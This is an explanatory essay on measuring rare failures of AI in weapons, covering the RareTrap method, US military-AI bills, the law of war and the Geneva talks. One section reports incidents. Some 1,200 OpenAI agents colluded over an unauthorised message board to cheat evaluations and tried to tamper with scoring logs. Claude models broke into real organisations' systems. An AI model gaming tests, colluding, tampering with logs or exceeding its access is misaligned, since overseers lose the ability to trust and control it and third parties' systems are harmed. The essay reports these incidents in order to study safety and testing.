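*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method for estimating the probability of a rare failure in steps, without access to the model's internals. For example, a tester might find the level of bad behaviour that one prompt in ten reaches, vary the prompts that reached it, and find the next level that one in ten of the new prompts reaches. Six such steps multiply to a probability of one in a million. In tests on models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,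 as few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces a very long, wasteful answer.

The researchers in that study say their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because the prompts came from a mathematical recipe. The stepwise approach could still suit a target classifier. Testers could look for scenes in which the software is 20% sure that an ambulance is a tank, then 40%, and so on. The approach would work badly if a failure had no intermediate steps, for example if one paint scheme made the software switch from being confident that it saw an ambulance to being confident that it saw a tank.

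These methods are better at showing that a model is too dangerous than that it is safe enough. If a weapon's limit is one wrongful attack in a million and forecasts can be wrong by a factor of 20, a forecast of one in 1,000 is still a good reason to reject it. But a forecast of one in two million is a poor reason to accept it, because the true rate could be one in 100,000, ten times the limit.

### Models that broke into real systems

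In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

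According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days on tricking the scoring software, and tried to tamper with its logs. One of the investigators called the case "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

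Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a human error in configuring an outside company's test environment had connected it to the real internet. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case.

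Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The incidents also show how hard it is to count failures afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 test records, missed the fourth case. The company then searched 481 million records and found no more. Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither is a useful failure rate, because nobody has said how many of those records gave Claude a real chance to break into anything.

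These cases do not show that an armed drone would go out of control, and they provide no error rate for choosing targets. The developers had asked the models to hack, and Anthropic had removed safeguards that its released models have. A classifier that only labels vehicles also cannot take actions such as setting up a message board.

They are more relevant to a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to plan and act. A model with wrong information about its surroundings could mistake a real operation for an exercise and fire live missiles. The OpenAI case also shows that copies of a model may not be independent even if they run in separate environments. A calculation that multiplied the failure rates of 1,200 isolated agents would have been invalid once the agents began to communicate.

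Language models have also made rare, extreme choices in simulated crises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played the leaders of rival countries. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally turned to extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Those were older, off-the-shelf models that nobody had prepared for the task, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current military system would do this. But an official who looked only at a model's typical choices would have missed the rare violent ones, which mattered most.

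### Who could gather the evidence

No single party has all the evidence needed for a good estimate. The developer knows how it trained the model and can examine the model's internals, which several of the new methods require, but it usually has no records of classified missions. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on recent private conversations were off by an average factor of about 1.8, compared with 2.4 for forecasts based on an older public collection. The developer holds such private records for ordinary chatbots, but the armed forces hold them for military use.

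The military also knows more about the enemy's decoys, the terrain and the rules for opening fire, but it may have bought the model without any right to look inside it. Browne and Bailey recommend writing data rights into contracts so that the armed forces can inspect and update the model. Without those rights, military testers can still use an outside method such as RareTrap or run a very large number of trials.

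Either the developer or the Pentagon could fill part of the gap. A developer's engineers with security clearances could apply the company's methods to military data if the Pentagon let them see it. The Pentagon's testers could do the same work if the developer gave them the model's internals, but developers guard these closely because a thief could use them to copy the model. In both cases, the organisation running the test would want to sell the weapon or use it.

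The hacking incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to try working with outside investigators. OpenAI let the three investigators work on its premises for a total of six days and kept the right to redact their report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, that covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

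According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to trace the causes of misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs rewarded it, and says a full one could take weeks or months. An investigation of a weapon would need the same access to the developer, and clearance to see what the weapon had done. The Pentagon's independent testing office could do this work if it had the specialists, but it lost about half its staff in 2025.

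### Is the model better than what it replaces?

A defender of AI weapons can reply that an AI system should be compared with whatever it replaces, not held to a one-in-a-million failure rate. Soldiers shoot the wrong people, and older weapons hit the wrong targets. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than they do, refusing to use it will lead to more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993. Surgeons make many errors, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

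They also explained why military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones. Military systems depend on advanced technology to protect against the enemy, but simple, conservative designs are better at protecting against a system's own faults.

Comparing the machine with soldiers is fair, and it makes the evidence much easier to obtain. If soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fired on one car in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a machine did better, rather than the three million needed to show a one-in-a-million failure rate. Holding the machine to that stricter rate would lead to more drivers being killed, because soldiers with a higher failure rate would stay at the checkpoint.

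But a comparison with humans requires a known human error rate, and armed forces seldom publish one. Even a known rate can be unreliable if it comes from too few cases. Patriot's 18% error rate in 2003 came from only 11 attacks, so the underlying rate could have been anything from about 2% to 52%. Fifteen attacks without a mistake would be enough to claim that a new system beats 18%. Patriot's record is also a poor standard because some of its errors were avoidable.

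A lower error rate can still mean more victims if the new system attacks more often. Suppose analysts approve 100 targets a month and get 10 wrong. Software that gets 5% wrong but proposes 1,000 targets a month will produce 50 wrongful attacks. A fair comparison has to count expected deaths over a month or a whole campaign, including the deaths that faster attacks prevent.

Comparing averages also leaves out common-cause failures, in which one fault makes many units fail at once. Bad orders, poor training and faulty intelligence can affect many soldiers too, but 10,000 soldiers are still far less likely to all attack the wrong target on the same day than 10,000 copies of one model.

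Armed forces could measure much of this before a war. They could show experienced soldiers and the AI system the same recorded scenes, with smoke, decoys and civilians, and give both the same time to decide. If the soldiers were wrong once in 1,000 scenes and the system once in 2,000, each would have to judge nearly 40,000 scenes for testers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Soldiers in a quiet room would probably do better than soldiers under fire, so the test might understate the system's advantage. It would also leave out anything an enemy invented after the recordings were made.

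## Limits set by legislatures and treaties

Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted the final say on when an AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that setting such limits is Congress's job. Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI between March and July 2026, but only one contains anything like a maximum error rate. None had become law by early December. In November, governments meeting in Geneva failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and agreed to keep talking until 2028.

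### What a law could do that a contract cannot

A law would bind every supplier. Anthropic's refusal had little effect on the military's use of AI because other companies accepted the terms it had rejected. If Congress had set the same limit, a cautious developer would not have lost the work to a less cautious one. A law is also harder to undo than Pentagon policy, which a deputy secretary can change with a memo, as one did for cluster munitions.

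Senator Elissa Slotkin told NBC News that "it's our responsibility to legislate this", according to WCBM. Senator Mark Kelly thought suppliers could have a say too, calling it reasonable to expect any contractor to believe there are things the US military should not do, GovExec (2026) reported.

### A bill with an error rate

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 17 March, less than three weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

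The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, and could not delegate that decision. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Congress would receive the test results within five days.

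Slotkin's waiver would set a threshold without giving a number. The Pentagon would have to document how often its own people make mistakes, which armed forces seldom do. The threshold could also rule out a bad system. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the Pentagon's Maven software correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's score fell to 30% in snow. If the analysts did the same job in the same conditions, the waiver would not have allowed software with a 40% error rate to replace people with a 16% error rate.

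The comparison applies only to weapons that need a waiver, so it sets no limit on the error rate of a drone whose operators exercise "appropriate" judgement. Like the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, it leaves out civilian deaths that the commander expected and accepted. It also compares average rates, which can hide a shared fault.

In its summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), Senator Slotkin's office argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits" of AI. This stricter position is hard to reconcile with a waiver that depends on how well the AI performs.

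Observers quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* disagreed about the bill. One called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that would probably make the bill meaningless. Another thought its exceptions were very strict, but conceded that the Pentagon would always find a way around Congress.

### What the other bills require

Democratic senators Chris Coons, Jack Reed and Adam Schiff introduced broader bills on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put much of the text by Coons and Reed into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, the main law on defence policy. The House committee wrote a shorter version.

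| Proposal | Maximum error rate | Human decision | Reporting | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | For waivers only: no worse than trained people | "Appropriate" judgement and supervision | Every waiver, to Congress | Defence secretary, for waivers |
| Coons and Reed | None | Depends on the level of risk | Notice to Congress of certain exempt weapons | Defence secretary, for those exemptions, unless Congress objects |
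| Schiff | None | A designated commander controls the use of force | Records of targeting; a database of incidents | Three senior officials |
| Senate defence bill | None | "Ultimate human responsibility" | A database of failures and near misses | The Pentagon's existing senior reviews, made law |
| House defence bill | None | Left to an updated Pentagon directive | A programme for reporting incidents | Left to the same directive |

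Coons and Reed's bill would exempt some weapons from review if the defence secretary judged them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and people supervised them continuously. This resembles Slotkin's comparison, but the secretary makes the judgement and the alternative need not be a human. A poor weapon could qualify if the one it replaced was worse. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), presents the bill as a way to keep up with China and Russia by moving quickly but carefully.

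Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make one commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. It would also require that a drone that lost contact with its operator attack only targets that a person had already selected, which testers could check fairly easily. A cloud-only contract imposes this restriction indirectly, but the bill would make it law and apply it to every supplier's model. It would also rule out drones that select their own targets after losing contact, which are the drones that jamming makes most attractive to armed forces.

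Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require uncertain or anomalous outputs to go to a person for further review. That helps only if the software can flag the outputs that are likely to be wrong, and a learned model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. He and the Republican Tom Cotton also proposed a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills, which matters because a reviewer who can no longer identify targets cannot correct the software.

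A bipartisan bill from July would require commanders, for five years, to check every AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An independent source can catch errors that a second AI model would share with the first, but it can also be wrong. The military's outdated record of the school in Minab might have counted as a non-AI source, and Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike there. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal force. The word "or" would let the Pentagon choose oversight, the weakest of the three.

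### The defence authorisation act

The act for fiscal year 2026, the latest in force, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The provision, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable AI measures, does not set an error rate.

The Senate committee's draft for 2027 goes much further. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI. The draft's central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", means that a commander or operator understands the situation and can supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, and ensure that it complies with the law. An academic quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) said Congress was responding to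 a fear that civilians might die without a clear human decision-maker.

The definition describes what people must be able to do, but the Patriot crews of 2003 were also able to intervene. Whether this ability prevents mistakes depends on how much time and information people have, and Just Security criticises the bills for not specifying either. It also notes that none of the bills limits the pace of attacks. US and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days. At that pace, an error rate of 1% would mean 170 mistaken strikes.

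The Senate draft keeps Slotkin's three bans but drops her waiver. Just Security calls the result stronger, and it is in the sense that no defense secretary could waive the ban. But dropping the waiver also removes the only error-rate test in any of the proposals. The acceptable risk would then depend on the meaning of "appropriate", which the Pentagon would largely decide for itself.

The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing reviews into law and require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress would also have to fund the testing for the requirement to have much effect.

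The House version defers more to the Pentagon. It would have the department update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI systems that recommend targets, which the directive does not currently cover. ARI, an advocacy group, complained that the House version failed to strengthen the requirements for human control.

Advocates were still pressing for safeguards in late October, when the Center for American Progress published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in December, so the Senate committee's rules were not yet law. The separate bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

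### Is Congress too slow, and a law too rigid?

Nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum, Congress had not enacted any of these limits, and the Pentagon had already moved nearly all its classified AI work to other companies' models. Slotkin said that "we're unhealthy as a political system" and that Congress paid more attention to subjects like Greenland.

A fixed rule could also do harm. If Congress required a person to approve every shot, a base might have no defence against a sudden drone attack. If it set a maximum error rate for today's weapons, the figure might soon be too lax for better models or too strict for an emergency. The July bill partly addresses this problem by exempting missile defence.

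These are good objections to writing one number into a statute, but they are weaker against a law about procedure. Congress could require a named official to set a maximum error rate for each weapon before testing begins, state it per attack and for the whole fleet, and tell the relevant committees about any change. The official could then adjust the limit within days. Congress would not need to know the right number, only whether somebody had chosen one and whether the weapon met it. The official might still choose a very loose limit, but would have to defend it.

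Safeguards may also cause less delay than critics suppose. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, argues that bureaucracy and slow purchasing, not ethics policies, hold back the Pentagon's use of AI. He thinks armed forces need rules mainly so that their weapons work as intended.

### What the law of war requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine, while developing or buying a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

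Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The article also does not specify when a software change creates a new weapon, so it is unclear whether a drone that has passed review must be reviewed again if its model is replaced.

The reviewers apply three main rules on attacks. Distinction allows armed forces to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects, and requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

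None of these rules sets an error rate, though a known rate affects how they apply. Suppose a drone picks the wrong vehicle in one attack out of 50, while a missile guided by a trained observer does so in one out of 500. If both are available and equally useful, the rule of precaution favours the missile. If only the drone is available, the commander has to judge whether the attack is worth the risk.

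The law mostly weighs attacks one at a time, so nobody might ever have to justify the total number of civilian deaths. If one drone attack in 50 hits the wrong vehicle, and those vehicles carry four civilians on average, each attack has an expected toll of 0.08 deaths (4 ÷ 50). A commander might accept that in order to destroy an ammunition lorry, but a thousand such attacks would kill about 80 civilians. Lawyers also disagree about whether mistaken targets belong in this calculation, since commanders normally apply it to bystanders near a real target.

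### Is an unreliable weapon indiscriminate?

Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that this covers a drone with a high error rate, because nobody who launches it can be sure what it will attack. Others reply that every weapon sometimes misses, and that the rule is about weapons nobody can aim. They think where a weapon is used matters more than its error rate, so a classifier that cannot tell a bus from a tank might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town.

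The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave some support to both views. In 2007 it convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rockets fired at Zagreb from the extreme end of their range. It found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that distance, so inaccuracy can make a weapon's use unlawful.

In 2011, the judges who tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not explained where it came from, and a majority overturned Gotovina's conviction. A court that set an error rate for AI weapons would face the same objection unless it took the figure from a treaty or an accepted military standard.

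The law generally excuses an honest mistake by a soldier who took proper care. That excuse is less convincing for a commander who knew that the software got one target in 50 wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about civil liability. It argues that since AI agents are known to act unpredictably, their unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, and those who deploy them cannot use it to deny responsibility.

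### The Red Cross's case against any acceptable rate

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. It also proposes requiring that a person be able to step in.

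One argument for limiting unpredictable weapons is that commanders must anticipate what an attack will do before they can judge whether it is lawful. If they cannot anticipate its effects, they cannot make that judgement, even if the weapon has worked well so far. On this view, a low failure rate, even one in a million, does not resolve the problem.

A weapon can fail often and still be predictable. If its classifier always fails in fog, for example, a commander can keep it on the ground in fog. But a fleet with a rare shared fault is unpredictable even if its average failure rate is low, and the Red Cross's test would exclude it.

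The word "sufficiently" still leaves somebody to decide how much unpredictability is too much, since every weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Applied strictly, the test would exclude any weapon controlled by today's frontier models, including an interceptor in space with nobody nearby. It might also exclude a system that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The Red Cross could answer that nobody should trust a system they do not understand, even if it makes few mistakes on average. That argument is strong for a weapon used in a town, but much weaker for one used in orbit.

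### The talks in Geneva

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum that Norway and its allies left in 2007 to write the cluster munitions treaty. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

Many governments want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, much as the Red Cross proposes. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Russia and the United States have long argued that existing law is enough if armed forces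 apply it properly.

The attempt failed on 21 November. The conference instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus", by 2028, an instrument that need not be legally binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to Russia, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) to Russia and the United States. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but campaigners called it "watered-down".

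The states that want a treaty could leave the forum again and negotiate without Russia and the United States. That would be quicker, but the treaty would not bind two of the countries most likely to build these weapons. It would also be harder to police than the ban on cluster munitions, which leave recognisable fragments. The wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target, and an armed force could switch between the two with an update.

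Reed has called for formal international norms on military AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). But even the treaty most states wanted would probably have dealt with human control and types of targets, leaving armed forces to choose their own error rates.

### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed general law on AI, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU law therefore regulates software that sorts job applications more closely than software that selects people to attack. The exclusion leaves decisions about the acceptable risk of military systems to national governments, which guard their control of defence. Constantin points out that a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, and no regulator to turn to.

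### An independent assessor with security clearance

Under one proposal, a technical body that neither sells nor uses the weapon would measure its risk. Its staff would need clearance to see military records and a legal right to examine the developer's model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could set the terms for the investigators they let in.

The Pentagon's testing office is the existing body closest to this role, and the Senate draft would give it much of the job. But the defence secretary can shrink the office, as Hegseth did in 2025. An assessor that answered to Congress would be safer from such cuts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already employs auditors with security clearances, though it would need many more AI specialists.

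Those specialists would be hard to find, because most work for AI developers and may want to return to those jobs. The assessments would also be hard to fit into Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models. A sensible compromise would be to clear low-risk uses quickly and keep long assessments for weapons that attack people.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the public could not check the assessor's work. The assessor could publish a weapon's overall error rate but keep secret the conditions that cause errors. An enemy would learn little from a rate of one wrong target in 400, but a great deal from a list of the camouflage patterns that fool the software.

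The assessor's powers would also need limits. If it could forbid a weapon, unelected experts would be deciding how much risk soldiers and civilians must bear, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. But officials could ignore an assessor that only gave advice, as they did for years with Sandia's warnings about nuclear bombs. As a middle course, the assessor could measure the rate and report to Congress, and the official who accepts the risk could be required to respond in writing.

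Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that links each AI system to a person or organisation responsible for it. The registry would help establish who must answer for a wrongful attack. It would not measure how often such attacks happen, so it could supplement a technical assessor but not replace one.
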